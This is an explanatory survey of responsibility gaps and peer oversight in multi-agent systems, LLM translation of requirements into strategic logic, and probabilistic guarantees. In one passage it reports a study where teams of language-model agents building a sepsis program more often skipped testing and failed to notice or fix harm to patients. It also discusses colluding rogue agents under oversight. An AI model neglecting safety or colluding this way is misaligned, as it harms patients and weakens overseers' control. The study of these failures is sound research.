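*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) extends the definition to groups. A group is responsible if it could have avoided the harm and no smaller group within it could. The two robots in the corridor are therefore responsible as a pair. The paper also requires a uniform strategy, so an agent isn't responsible for failing to use information it never had.

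### Frankfurt's principle, and why Frankfurt rejected it

The definition comes from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Researchers often credit this principle to Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), but Frankfurt stated it to argue that it is false.

In the main counterexample, Black wants Jones to do something and will force him to if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt thinks he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt proposes instead that people are not responsible if they acted *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

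The formal definition implies that an agent that couldn't have prevented a harm isn't responsible for it, a view Frankfurt rejected. Suppose a saboteur has rewired robot 1 so that any attempt to wait in w would make it go. Robot 1 chooses to go anyway and hits robot 2. It had no strategy that avoided a crash, so it isn't responsible under the definition, even though the rewiring played no part in what happened. Yazdanpanah and colleagues discuss a supposed Frankfurt case in which medication makes someone shoot another person, and conclude that the shooter isn't responsible. But their case differs from Frankfurt's because the medication causes the shooting, while Black, the would-be intervener in Frankfurt's example, does nothing.

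The formal definition also treats a necessary condition for responsibility as a sufficient one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) lists the ability to do otherwise as one requirement among several, and notes that we often excuse people who act in ignorance. But the formal definition is stricter than the principle in requiring that the agent could have guaranteed safety. Each robot in the corridor could have stepped to the other side, but neither could have ensured safety by doing so. "Responsible" here means that an agent had the power to prevent the harm, which doesn't settle whether it deserves blame.

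### Three factories and three lakes

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, start from an example with three factories that must each dump their waste into a lake: F1 into A or B, F2 into B or C, and F3 into A or C. If two factories use the same lake, its fish die, which counts as harm.

If the factories choose simultaneously, nobody is ever responsible. Any two factories share a lake that the third cannot use, so the third cannot prevent them from both dumping their waste there.

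Now suppose the factories choose in the order F1, F2, F3, and each sees the earlier choices.

| F1 | F2 | F3 | Fish | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | survive | |
| A | B | A | die | F3 |
| A | C | A or C | die | nobody |
| B | C | A | survive | |
| B | C | C | die | F3 |
| B | B | A or C | die | nobody |

F3 is responsible for two of the six harmful runs, because it could still have saved the fish when its turn came. No single agent is responsible for the other four, which form a responsibility gap. F2 is never responsible, since even its best choice leaves F3 able to kill the fish. Yet F2 can kill the fish whatever the others do, by choosing C if F1 chose A, or B if F1 chose B.

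Giving two factories to one owner closes the gap if they are F2 and F3, but not if they are any other pair. The owner of F2 and F3 can respond to F1's choice of A with B and C, and to its choice of B with C and A, so it can save the fish from the start and is responsible whenever they die. An owner of F1 and F2 cannot save the fish, because F3 chooses last. An owner of F1 and F3 cannot either, because F2 can make the fish impossible to save whichever choice F1 makes. In both cases the same four runs have no responsible agent.

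### Peer oversight with six factories

Mohsen and Naumov say that a system has peer k-oversight if, for every harmful outcome, at least k agents are responsible. One-oversight means there is no gap. The crossing has two-oversight, since both robots are responsible for any crash.

The main example adds three factories to the first three. F4 can use the same lakes as F1, F5 the same as F2, and F6 the same as F3. Each lake now serves four factories, and its fish die only if all four use it. The factories dump their waste in order, from F1 to F6. If one AI agent makes all six decisions, it can spread the waste evenly, so the system has one-oversight. Two other arrangements give two-oversight.

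Of the three agents, Red decides for factories F1 and F4, Amber for F2 and F5, and Green for F3 and F6. This example looks at the lakes after the first three factories have acted.

1. If each lake has received one portion, no harm can follow. Only two of the remaining factories can use any given lake, so no lake can end up with more than three portions.
2. Otherwise one lake has two portions, another has one and the third has none. Only the lake with two portions can still reach four, and only if both remaining factories that can use it do so. Different agents control those two factories, and either agent can save the fish by choosing the other lake. If the fish die, both agents are responsible.

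In the two-agent case, Pink decides for F1, F2 and F3, and Purple then decides for F4, F5 and F6. Each agent can put one portion in each lake. If one does, the other can contribute at most two portions to any lake. Either agent can therefore keep every lake at three portions or fewer, so both are responsible if fish die.

With two agents, each can guarantee safety from the start, but with three, none can. Red, for example, cannot because it controls no factory that can use lake C. After F1 chooses, one agent can guarantee safety. If F1 used lake A, lake B can no longer receive four portions, and Green can protect A and C by sending one portion to each. If F1 used lake B, Amber can protect B and C in the same way. A second agent can guarantee safety by the time F3 has chosen.

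### Why k agents are enough

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some assignment of the decisions to agents gives k-oversight, then some assignment to just k agents does too. Their models are turn-based graphs, which may contain cycles.

The proof gives each state a number: the smallest number of responsible agents on any run from that state to harm. Harmful end states have the number 0, and states from which no run leads to harm have the number infinity. The number has two useful properties:

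- It falls by at most one in each step. An agent that can guarantee safety keeps that power when someone else moves, so only the agent making the move can lose it.
- Every decision state has a move that doesn't lower the number. If the agent in control can guarantee safety, it can choose a move that preserves this power. If it can't, any move will do.

We can now reassign the decisions so that agent 1 controls every state numbered 1, agent 2 every state numbered 2, and so on up to k. With k-oversight, every starting state has a number of at least k, and a run that ends in harm has to bring that number down to 0 without skipping any. It must therefore fall from 2 to 1 at some point, for example, through a move by agent 2. But agent 2 can always choose a move that doesn't lower the number, and if it does so every time, harm never occurs. The same is true of each of the k agents, so each can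 prevent harm by itself from the start.

To find out whether k-oversight is possible at all, the algorithm computes the highest number that each state could have under any assignment:

1. Give index 0 to every state from which harm is certain, whatever anyone does.
2. Take all states that have an index so far, and add every state with at least one move into that set. Then keep adding states whose moves all lead into the set, until nothing changes. Give the new states the next index.
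3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states. Any states left over have index infinity.

The index is the number of avoidable mistakes that separate a state from harm. If every starting state has an index of at least k, k-oversight is possible, and the agents can divide the states by index as in the proof. If any starting state has a lower index, no assignment works.

With three factories, harm is certain once F1 and F2 have chosen A and C, or B and B. All earlier states have index 1, so redistribution can close the gap but cannot produce two-oversight. With six factories, the starting state has index 3, so three-oversight is possible, for example if Pink keeps F1, F2 and F3 and three other agents each take one of the remaining factories. If fish die, Pink and the two agents whose factories added the last two portions are responsible.

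By the theorem, three agents can replace these four. After Pink's choices, one agent makes the first remaining decision that affects the endangered lake and another makes the second. Which agent controls F5 then depends on which lake is in danger. The theorem allows control to shift this way because it assumes that any agent can make any decision in any state, which may be unrealistic if the agents are separate companies or machines.

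The algorithm takes polynomial time in the size of the graph but, as with ATL checking, the graph can be exponentially larger than a compact description of the system. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) studies systems described by a Boolean formula, in which each agent acts once in a fixed order. It proves that just checking whether such a system has a gap is Π₃-complete, so an efficient method is very unlikely.

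### Does oversight protect against collusion?

Mohsen and Naumov claim that (k+1)-oversight is a defence against k colluding agents. This is correct as a claim about ability. Suppose every loyal agent guarantees safety as soon as it can do so by itself. If harm still occurred, at least k+1 agents would be responsible, so at least one of them would be loyal. But that agent would already have prevented the harm. So the k colluders cannot cause harm, and the loyal agents don't need to agree on a plan or know who the colluders are.

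The collusion threshold is therefore at least k, but oversight is a stronger requirement. Suppose three agents vote in turn on a harmful proposal, and the majority decides. No single agent can force the harm. Yet if all three vote in favour, none is responsible, because neither of the first two could have stopped the other agents from outvoting them, and the third voted after the first two had already decided the outcome.

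The rule works only if a loyal agent knows when it can guarantee safety and how. Mohsen and Naumov's strategies assume that agents see the current state. With three factories, for example, the owner of F2 and F3 can save the fish only if it sees what F1 chose. Otherwise, any plan it adopts will kill fish for at least one of F1's possible choices. In the two six-factory arrangements, agents don't need to see each other's choices. Pink or Purple can put one portion in each lake. Red, Amber and Green can each use one lake for their first factory and the other lake for their second, and any two agents who do this protect all three lakes.

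A loyal agent must also be willing to act, and the definition doesn't ensure this. Pink may be careless because Purple can still put things right, while Purple assumes that Pink was careful. Jiang and Naumov therefore regard it as a defect if two or more agents can be responsible for the same harm, and they call this diffusion of responsibility. Bystanders may leave it to each other to intervene, and each can blame the others afterwards.

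Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a similar effect among language-model agents. They asked either one agent or a team of nine, all running the same model, to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with two other Claude models and 5 points or less with another two.

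The Mythos teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it was harming patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Across all the models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The eight coders in each team could run the program and edit files in a shared workspace, so a lack of tools doesn't explain the difference. Srinivasan and colleagues did not measure k-oversight, but their results are a reason not to rely on it alone. Having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, did not reliably close the gap.

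The most reliable remedy was to write a safety document and name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This also worked best on a second task, building a news recommender, although the three behaviours explained less of the gap there. An engineer could combine the two ideas by giving several agents the power to prevent harm and making one of them answerable for checking. The others would still have to act if the lead were the rogue agent.

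Oversight can also leave nobody responsible for a failure to act, which matters in any system where inaction can cause harm. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, describe the rule for launching Minuteman II missiles, under which the US president must give the order and two officers must turn their keys at the same time. Any of the three can prevent a launch, so all three are responsible if one occurs. But if a justified launch fails to happen, nobody is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed it. By regularity, no agent can guarantee an action that two agents can each still block.

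### Responsibility for making harm unavoidable

F2 can kill the fish by itself but is never counterfactually responsible, which many people would find hard to accept. On a rival view, an agent is responsible if its move removed the last chance of avoiding harm. F2 is then responsible for the four runs in the gap, and F3 for the other two. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, proves that when agents take turns, exactly one agent makes this decisive move on each run.

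For an agent to be responsible, Shi requires not only that it made the decisive move but also that it could guarantee the outcome from the start and kept that power throughout. Suppose a doctor neglects a dangerously ill patient for six days and then gives a treatment that is certain to work. The treatment makes the cure unavoidable, but the patient could have died before then, so the doctor deserves no credit for ensuring the cure. F2 and F3 pass this test, since each can kill the fish whatever the others do.

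Mohsen and Naumov reply that two-oversight is impossible if at most one agent can be responsible for each harmful run. That is a good reason not to use the rival definition to count a system's safeguards, but it gives no reason to think F2 is innocent. An investigator would still want to know who made the fatal choice.

They also consider counting an agent as responsible if it meets either definition. This closes the gap in the three-factory example without changing ownership. But it never raises the highest level of oversight that redistribution can achieve, because the same index still sets the limit.

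The group definition closes the gap less convincingly. If F1 chooses A and F2 chooses C, the responsible group is F2 and F3, who together could have saved the fish. Yazdanpanah and colleagues divide responsibility within a group according to what each member adds to the group's power, so F2 and F3 would get half each, even though the fish could no longer be saved when F3's turn came.

Under Shi's notion of higher-order responsibility, only F2 is second-order responsible. An agent is second-order responsible if nobody is counterfactually responsible for the harm, but the agent could have ensured that somebody would be counterfactually responsible for any harm that occurred. After F1 chose A, F2 could have chosen B, and F3 would then have been counterfactually responsible for any harm.

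The same reasoning applies to clemency for prisoners on death row, which in many US states requires the support of both a board and the governor. If the board refuses first and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent, neither is counterfactually responsible for the execution, because the board could not have guaranteed clemency and the governor could not overrule the board. But the board is second-order responsible, because supporting the petition would have left the decision to the governor alone.

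## Can language models write the formulas and the strategies?

Most safety requirements start as English sentences that someone has to translate into formulas. Language models can now do much of this translation, and they can also propose strategies for a coalition. A program can check a proposed strategy against a model of the system, but no program can prove that a formula means what the writer of the English sentence intended.

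### Each rover alone, or all the rovers together?

*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* gives this example of an ambiguous requirement: "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area." Suppose there are three rovers, and h₁ means that rover 1 is in a hazardous area, and so on. The sentence then has two readings:

- **Distributive:** each rover can do this alone. ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G¬h₁ ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩G¬h₂ ∧ ⟨⟨3⟩⟩G¬h₃
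- **Collective:** the rovers can do it jointly. ⟨⟨1,2,3⟩⟩G(¬h₁ ∧ ¬h₂ ∧ ¬h₃)

The distributive reading implies the collective one by superadditivity, the law that combines the guarantees of disjoint coalitions. The converse is false. In the corridor example, two robots can together avoid a collision by picking different sides, but neither can guarantee this alone.

The paper's own formulas use three numbered labels for the distributive reading and a single label, in_hazardous_area, for the collective one. As written, neither formula implies the other, because nothing in the logic connects the single label to the numbered ones. The engineer has to add that in_hazardous_area means "at least one rover is in a hazardous area".

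The paper also traces the ambiguity to the words "a hazardous area", which could mean one particular area or a different one for each rover. But the two formulas differ in who has to cooperate, not in which area to avoid. Even if the sentence is about one particular area, it is still unclear whether each rover has to avoid it alone or with help.

If nobody can ask the writer what they meant, the safer reading depends on how the formula will be used. Acar and Goldweber (2026) point out in *Safe Autoformalization* that a formula to be enforced must be sufficient for what the writer meant, so that nothing can satisfy the formula and still violate the requirement. A formula used as an assumption must be necessary, meaning it follows from what the writer meant. An engineer should therefore try to prove the distributive formula about the rovers, but assume only the collective one in later proofs.

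The order is reversed for abilities to do harm. "The robots cannot force a crash" could mean that neither robot can force one alone, ¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩F crash ∧ ¬⟨⟨2⟩⟩F crash (the distributive reading), or that they cannot force one together, ¬⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F crash (the collective reading). The collective reading is stronger, by coalition monotonicity. At the crossing, only the distributive reading is true.

### Translating 1,100 sentences

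To test language models on such sentences, two experts wrote 1,100 English requirements by hand, each with its ATL or ATL\* translation, and three specialists reviewed them. Many are straightforward, and the others each use one of five constructions that make it harder to work out who can do what.

| Construction | Example | What the translator has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Right dislocation | "They can eventually ensure the game ends, the players" | "They" are the players. |
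| Left dislocation | "The vending machine, Mary can ensure it will work" | The agent is Mary, not the machine. |
| Verb phrase ellipsis | A drone can guarantee its return to base, "and the rover can too" | The rover has the same kind of ability, separately from the drone. |
| Right node raising | "Bob has, but Albert has not, a strategy" to keep a machine running | Both share one goal, and "not" applies to Albert's ability, not to the goal. |
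| Quantifier scope | "Every rover can guarantee…" | There are two readings, and the translator must give both. |

The researchers tested two proprietary models and four small open ones on 218 sentences. They ran each model with and without seven worked examples in the prompt. They also fine-tuned the small models, training them further on 765 of the other sentences. The table shows the share of translations with the right meaning, as judged by another language model, Llama-3.3-70B.

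| Model | No examples | With examples | Fine-tuned, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.611 | 0.843 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.694 | 0.856 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0.239 | 0.349 | 0.766 |
| Qwen-3B | 0.151 | 0.367 | 0.801 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.275 | 0.417 | 0.818 |
| Qwen-Coder-7B | 0.298 | 0.463 | 0.844 |

The best small model came within 0.012 of GPT-5.4's accuracy, a difference of fewer than three sentences. A company that doesn't want to send its requirements to an outside provider can therefore get about the same accuracy on its own machines. None of the models could reason step by step before answering or correct a malformed formula, so a careful user would probably get higher scores.

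Before fine-tuning, the small models often got the syntax wrong, for instance by using CTL quantifiers instead of coalitions. After fine-tuning, most of the remaining errors were about who has which ability. On the 187 test sentences with one reading, the best version of each model scored between 0.85 and 0.88. On the 31 with two readings, GPT-5.4 scored 0.68, Qwen-Coder-7B 0.63 and Mistral-7B only 0.27. The models typically gave just one reading or merged the two into a single formula.

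### Who marks the translations?

Comparing each translation with the experts' formula symbol by symbol would have been far too strict. Without examples, GPT-5.4 matched the experts' formula exactly for only 21.3% of the sentences, although 69.4% of its translations had the right meaning. Many of the mismatches differed only in a label, such as patient_discharged instead of discharged. A solver can't check whether two such formulas are equivalent until somebody decides which labels correspond.

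The researchers therefore tried six language models as judges and compared their verdicts with those of two human experts on 598 translations. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Llama-3.3-70B did best, at 0.59. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, which are newer and stronger models, scored much lower, at 0.24 and 0.16. The sample deliberately included many translations on which the judges disagreed, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher.

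GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 were poor judges mainly because they rejected harmless changes of label, which they had been instructed to accept. When both rejected a translation that Llama had accepted, the experts agreed with Llama 160 times and disagreed with it 26 times. GPT-5.4 was just as strict with its own translations, scoring them 0.634 where Llama scored them 0.856. Across all six judges, GPT-5.4's translations averaged 0.681 and Qwen-Coder-7B's averaged 0.731, so the choice of judge affects the score more than the choice between these two translators.

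Even Llama's scores could be too high or too low. The judges had instructions to reject some formulas that are logically equivalent to the right one, such as true U p in place of F p, but the human experts accepted at least one wrong translation. The sentence was about a help desk that keeps a case open until someone confirms the resolution, along with two similar conditions. The model swapped the two sides of every "until", and "confirmed U open" is true as soon as the case is open, whatever happens afterward. All six judges rejected the translation. One of the two experts also rejected it at first, but after a discussion they agreed to count it as correct.

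### A correct check of the wrong formula

The best small model mistranslates about one sentence in six. If its errors were independent, it would translate a ten-sentence specification without a mistake only 18% of the time.

A model checker can't detect such a mistake. Suppose the requirement is that robot 1 can get across by itself, and the translator puts both robots in the coalition. The checker will correctly report that ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F done1 is true at w, but the intended formula, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F done1, is false there. If a mistranslation is too strong, the check may fail and someone will probably investigate, but if it is too weak, the system may pass and nobody has a reason to look again. The researchers built their translator into the model checker VITAMIN, whose parser rejects malformed formulas, but both of these formulas are well formed.

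Several other checks can catch such errors. None of the following was designed for ATL, but the ideas carry over.

If several translations of the same sentence into a formula aren't equivalent, the sentence may be ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this test to 64 requirements for a hemodialysis machine, translating each five times. A solver found disagreements among the translations for 12 requirements, and for none after the wording was clarified. One cause was that separate rules covered flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" mL/min, so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200.

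Agreement among translations doesn't show that they are right, however, because a model can make the same choice every time. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a programming task that didn't specify how to treat an empty word. Most of a model's direct translations settled on one reading. The other reading became prominent only when the researchers compared translations the model had produced using two different languages.

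**A tool can show the user a case where two formulas differ.** *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a method that finds an input satisfying one candidate formula but not the other, then asks the user whether that input should satisfy the requirement. In the experiments, a program that knew the right answer stood in for the user. For the rovers, the tool could use the corridor case and ask, "These two robots can avoid a collision only if they cooperate. Is that good enough?" People can answer this question without knowing how to read ATL.

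**A tool can translate the formula back into English.** *ClarifySTL* (2026) does this for several candidate formulas in a logic for continuous signals. A language model then compares the descriptions and writes a question for the user. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) suggests giving non-experts a short explanation of each part of the formula, and discusses a tool that draws the formula as a timeline. A timeline could show that the translator had swapped the two sides of an "until". It would be less useful for spotting a wrong coalition, because it shows what happens but not who can make it happen.

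Acar and Goldweber order candidate formulas by strength, using a solver to work out which ones imply which others. Their program starts from strong candidates that a language model judges to be sufficient. It moves to a weaker one only if the language model judges that the extra cases this allows still meet the requirement. The only dangerous error is wrongly accepting a step, since wrongly refusing one leaves a formula that is stricter than necessary but still safe.

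In 20 expert-reviewed cases about cloud security, this method always chose a safe formula, while the most common translation was unsafe in five. The researchers found at least three unsafe choices when they applied it to 152 further requirements. To use the method with ATL, a program would have to test whether one ATL formula implies another, which takes a lot of computation in the worst case but may be manageable for short formulas.

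The tested models are no longer the strongest. The versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 date from April 2025 and March 2026. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on translation into LTL and counted a formula as correct only if a program could show it was equivalent to the reference formula.

| Test sentences | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
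|---|---|---|
| Instructions to a robot | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Commands for a rover in a mine | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| Sentences with complex nested conditions | 74.0% | 73.3% |

LTL has no coalitions, so these results don't measure how well the newer models can identify which coalition has an ability. Even without that difficulty, the models get about a quarter of the complex sentences wrong.

### Strategies short enough to follow

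Language models can also help find strategies. In ATL, a strategy may prescribe a separate move for each of a million states. A human operator can't follow such a strategy, though a program can. Natural ATL (NatATL) therefore allows only natural strategies, which are short lists of rules. Each rule has a condition and an action, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition is true. The last condition is always ⊤ ("true"), so some rule always applies.

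Aruta, Malvone and Murano (2024), in *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability*, give this strategy for buying coffee from a machine:

1. If ¬coffee ∧ ¬selected ∧ ¬paid ∧ ¬error, select a drink.
2. If selected, pay.
3. If ⊤, do nothing.

The complexity of a strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions, not counting parentheses. Here it is 11 + 1 + 1 = 13. A coalition's complexity is the sum of the complexities of its members' strategies. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k ψ means that A can enforce ψ with natural strategies whose total complexity is at most k.

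At the crossing, robot 1 can avoid a crash with the single rule "if ⊤, wait", so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩^≤1 G¬crash is true at w. To get both robots across, they can use these rules, where "wait" also stands for a robot's only move when it has no choice:

| Robot | First rule | Otherwise | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | if ¬done1 ∧ ¬crash, go | wait | 6 |
| Robot 2 | if done1 ∧ ¬done2, go | wait | 5 |

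Robot 1 goes first and robot 2 follows, so ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩^≤11 F(done1 ∧ done2) is true. If a strategy has to depend on the past, its conditions can be patterns that match whole histories.

The limit k makes sense for people who have to remember what to do. *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* (2020) applies the idea to voters, who should be able to check that the system has counted their votes correctly. A simple strategy can still be impractical, for example if it would drain a drone's battery. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) therefore specifies how much of a resource each action uses and gives each agent a fixed budget.

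The limit is much less suitable for attackers, because the formula ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩^≤10 F harm rules out only simple attacks, and an AI system could carry out far more complicated ones.

Checking a given memoryless natural strategy is easy because the CTL method for other memoryless strategies also works here. Finding a strategy is harder. The 2024 checker tries the simplest strategies first, but the number of candidates can grow extremely fast. With three labels, three logical connectives and two actions, the theoretical upper limit is about 81 million candidates for k = 3 and 45 trillion for k = 4.

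### A language model proposes and a checker decides

Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, replace this search with guesses from Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Their program works as follows:

1. The language model receives the game structure, the coalition, the goal and the limit k. It writes a list of rules for each member of the coalition, or fails to produce a strategy.
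2. A parser rejects lists that are malformed or mention unknown agents or actions.
3. VITAMIN checks whether the strategy stays within the limit, uses only available moves and enforces the goal. If so, the program accepts the strategy.
4. If there is no acceptable strategy, an ordinary ATL check determines whether any strategy at all could enforce the goal. If none could, the program stops, because every natural strategy is also an ATL strategy. Otherwise the language model gets feedback and one more try.

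To test the program, five experts built small models with goals, then expanded them to 4,211 cases by renaming things and changing the models or goals. When dividing the cases into groups, they kept all variants of a case in the same group so that the test wouldn't contain renamed copies of cases used during development.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Accepted strategy, or no strategy proposed for an impossible goal | 1,298 |
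| Proposed strategy rejected ("false positive") | 41 |
| No strategy proposed although ATL allows one ("false negative") | 72 |

The first row accounts for 92% of the 1,411 evaluated cases. That total excludes 51 cases in which the language model's output hit a length limit. If we count those as failures, the share falls to 89%.

The 92% includes impossible goals, which the ATL check can identify without a language model, so it doesn't measure how often the language model finds a strategy when one exists. Some of the 72 "false negatives" may be correct answers, because the ATL check shows only that some strategy exists, and every such strategy may be more complex than k allows.

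Aruta and colleagues also compare their program with NatSTV, an earlier checker for natural strategies. NatSTV took less than a second with 6 states and about five minutes with 12, and ran out of time with 14. The new program took 70 seconds with 6 states but only 200 seconds with 50 states, a coalition of 11 agents and k = 100. But NatSTV searches for a strategy systematically, while the new program may fail to find one. The new program also has to fit a description of the whole game structure into the language model's prompt, which limits how large a system it can handle.

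### Why bad guesses do no harm

All 41 "false positives" were strategies that the checker rejected, so none of them would have misled an engineer. A formula such as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k ψ means that a suitable strategy exists, so a single example is enough to prove it. The checker tests the proposed strategy against every run that the strategy allows, and the result doesn't depend on where the strategy came from. With a less reliable language model, the checker would accept fewer strategies, but those would be just as good.

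This argument holds only if the checker has no bugs and both the model of the system and the formula are right. If a language model also translated the goal from English into the formula, a mistranslation could lead the checker to accept a strategy that enforces the wrong goal. The strategy may also depend on a gap in the model of the system, such as a missing move for a train passing a signal at danger. Natural strategies make such problems easier to spot, because an engineer can read their rules.

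If a language model fails to find a strategy, one may still exist. This matters most when the engineer hopes that ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F harm is false. If the language model finds a strategy and the checker accepts it, the system has a weakness, at least as modeled. If it finds none, the engineer still needs the ordinary ATL check to show that no strategy for a can force harm in the modeled system.

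## What can be promised when outcomes are random or agents learn?

In ATL, one bad run is enough to make a guarantee false. Suppose a robot has to stop once, and its brakes have a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G¬crash is then false, as it would be for a robot with no brakes at all. Probabilistic ATL (PATL) can tell these robots apart. Its formula

⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≥p ψ

means that A has strategies such that, whatever the other agents do, the run satisfies ψ with probability at least p.

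In PATL models, a combination of moves can lead to several possible next states, each with its own probability, instead of one fixed state. Strategies can also be random, giving each available move a probability after each history. Wind, which had to be an extra agent in ATL, can now be part of the transitions if the probability of each gust is known. A PATL guarantee averages over chance, but it must still hold whatever the other agents do.

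Small risks add up under G. If the robot stops 100 times a day with the same risk each time, it has a 3.6% chance of crashing within a year, and with probability 1 it will eventually crash. The formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩^≥p G¬crash is then false for every p above 0, so the engineer has to limit the goal to a fixed period, such as one year.

Random choices can help a coalition even when nothing else in the system is random. In the corridor, where two robots collide if they pick the same side, neither robot can rule out a collision on its own. But if robot 1 picks its side by tossing a fair coin, it avoids a collision with probability 1/2 whatever robot 2 does. It can't guarantee more, because robot 2 can also toss a coin.

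### Tossing a coin at the crossing

Randomness helps much more at the crossing. Robot 1 cannot enforce ¬crash U done1 at w, because robot 2 can go whenever robot 1 goes and wait whenever it waits. Now let ε be a small positive number, and let robot 1 follow this strategy:

- In w, go with probability ε and otherwise wait, choosing afresh in each round.
- In d2, go.

Robot 1 then gets across without a crash with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever robot 2 does. To prove this, we need to consider the two ways it could fail.

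1. The robots crash. This can happen only in a round where robot 2 goes. In the first such round, robot 1 also goes with probability ε, and they crash. Otherwise the system moves to d2. It leaves w in both cases and never returns, so robot 2 has only one chance to cause a crash, and the probability of a crash is at most ε.
2. The system stays in w forever. It stays for another round only if robot 1 waits, so the probability that it is still there after n rounds is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. This tends to 0 as n grows.

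So with probability at least 1 − ε, the system reaches d1 or d2 without a crash. In d1, robot 1 is already across. From d2, robot 1 crosses in the next step, and there is no other robot left for it to collide with.

For ε = 0.01, the numbers are as follows.

| What robot 2 does in w | Crash | Robot 1 gets across safely |
|---|---|---|
| goes at once | 1% | 99% |
| waits 100 rounds, then goes | 0.37% | 99.63% |
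| never goes | 0% | 100%, after 100 rounds on average |

A smaller ε makes a crash less likely but lengthens the wait. With ε = 0.001, robot 1 would take 1,000 rounds on average to get past a robot that never moves.

No strategy achieves probability 1. If robot 1's strategy ever gives "go" a positive probability while the system is still in w, robot 2 can wait until the first such round and go then, so the robots crash with positive probability. Otherwise, robot 2 can wait forever, and robot 1 never gets across.

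⟨⟨1⟩⟩^≥p(¬crash U done1) is true at w for every p below 1 and false for p = 1. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness*, call this winning "limit surely", as opposed to "almost surely", which means with probability 1. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) credits Kumar and Shiau (1981) with a similar game called Hide-or-Run, in which the player trying to reach the goal has no optimal strategy. The gap depends on simultaneous moves, since in finite games where the players take turns, both have optimal strategies for goals of this kind.

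Safety conditions have no such gap. Brice and colleagues prove that if a team can keep a system safe with probability as close to 1 as we like, it can do so with probability 1, and without randomising. Any violation takes only finitely many steps, so if one could happen at all, it would have positive probability. A random strategy that is safe with probability 1 therefore rules out every violation, and the team can pick any of the moves that strategy allows.

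Robot 1's strategy works only if robot 2 cannot see the current random choice before making its own move. The strategy still works if robot 2 knows ε and remembers every earlier round. But if robot 2 has the fast sensor, it can copy robot 1 within the step, and robot 1's chance of getting across falls to zero. The same would happen if robot 2 could predict the random-number generator.

Even without the sensor, a hostile robot 2 can cause a crash in one encounter in a hundred when ε = 0.01. An engineer who cannot accept that risk should make robot 1 wait.

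### When a team has no shared coin

When several agents randomise, it matters whether they can do so together. In an example from Brice and colleagues, two robots must get past a guarded door. In each round, each robot crosses or hides, and the guard scans one of them. If both cross, they break in the narrow doorway and fail for good. If one crosses alone, it gets through unless the guard is scanning it. If it is scanned, the team can try again.

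With a shared coin, the robots can choose at random which of them crosses. They never cross together, and each attempt has a one-in-two chance of success, so they succeed eventually with probability 1. With separate coins, each can cross with probability ε. In each round, the robot that the guard isn't scanning crosses alone with probability ε(1 − ε), and both cross with probability ε². All other rounds change nothing, so the team succeeds with probability

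ε(1 − ε) / (ε(1 − ε) + ε²) = 1 − ε.

Some coalitions can reach a goal limit surely, meaning with a probability as close to 1 as they like, but not with probability exactly 1. PATL's usual definition treats a coalition as a single player, so it assumes that members can coordinate their random choices with a shared coin. Brice and colleagues note that parts of a system that a company programs together and then ships separately may not have one. Deciding whether a coalition can reach a goal limit surely takes polynomial time with a shared coin but is NP-complete without one.

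### A rocket that may land in the wrong place

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025) applies PATL to Perun, an 11.5-metre rocket from the Polish company SpaceForest that carries experiments to altitudes of up to 150 km. The rocket is the only agent, and at each step it can keep its engine running or disengage it. A state counts as "good" if the rocket is close enough to its planned position, velocity and orientation for that moment. The researchers estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often each transition occurred in test flights and simulations.

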